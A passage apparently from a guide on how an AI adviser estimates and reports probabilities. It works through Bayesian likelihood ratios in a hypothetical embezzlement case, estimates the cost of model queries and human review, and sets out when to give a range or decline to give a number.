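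The third step might produce these results, all starting from odds of 1 to 4:

| Analysis | Door card | Cash payment | No fingerprints | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 69% |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 60% |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 62% |
| D | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 36% |
| E | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 75% |

A majority vote would favour guilt by four to one. But D differs from A only on the door card, because D alone considered that someone might have borrowed it. Suppose the opposed review then finds emails in which staff arrange to lend each other cards, but the emails don't show how often they do it. The judges decide the ratio for the card is between 1.5 and 3. Combining this with the lowest and highest values in the other two columns gives a probability of guilt between 23% and 64%.

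The adviser should report that range. It is enough to answer the employer's question, because even 64% is far below 95%, although it doesn't show whether the bookkeeper is more likely guilty than innocent. The adviser should also say that finding out who had the card that night would narrow the range most.

#### What it costs

The computing for one dispute of this size is cheap. Each analysis needs one question about the prior and two about each item of evidence, so five analyses take 35 questions. Asking about the verdict in three wordings and about each of the five people takes another 8, and three short debates take about 18. Potash's test of 1,590 questions cost $4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 with Grok 4.7. At those rates, about 61 questions would cost between 15 cents and $2.70, though long documents and web searches would add to this.

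Checks that need human judges take longer. Rahman and colleagues' judges took about 11 minutes per claim, so three people judging three inputs each would need about an hour and 40 minutes in total. Serious cases take far longer. The Simonshaven network took 26 hours, and the two judges of the COVID-19 debate spent about 100 hours each. For a question with little at stake, finding the flip values and asking again in a new conversation is probably enough.

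#### When to give a range or no number

The adviser can reasonably give a single number if the separate analyses produce odds within a factor of about 2 of each other and no plausible change to the inputs would alter the user's decision. If the analyses differ more than that, the adviser should give a range. These limits are a matter of judgement and should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

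The adviser should decline to give a probability if the range is too wide to help with any decision, if a hypothesis nobody has specified could easily be true, or if the verdict depends on an input based only on the model's impression. It can still list the evidence, give the ratios it can support, and say what information would help.

Uncertainty about a single input can make a probability useless, as estimates of COVID-19's origin show. With a ratio of 3 for the market cluster, Alexander's other figures put the probability of a lab leak at about 91%. With Miller's ratio of 10,000, they put it at about 0.3%. An adviser that considers both ratios reasonable has no useful probability to report. If it gives one anyway, it should explain which ratio it rejects and why.
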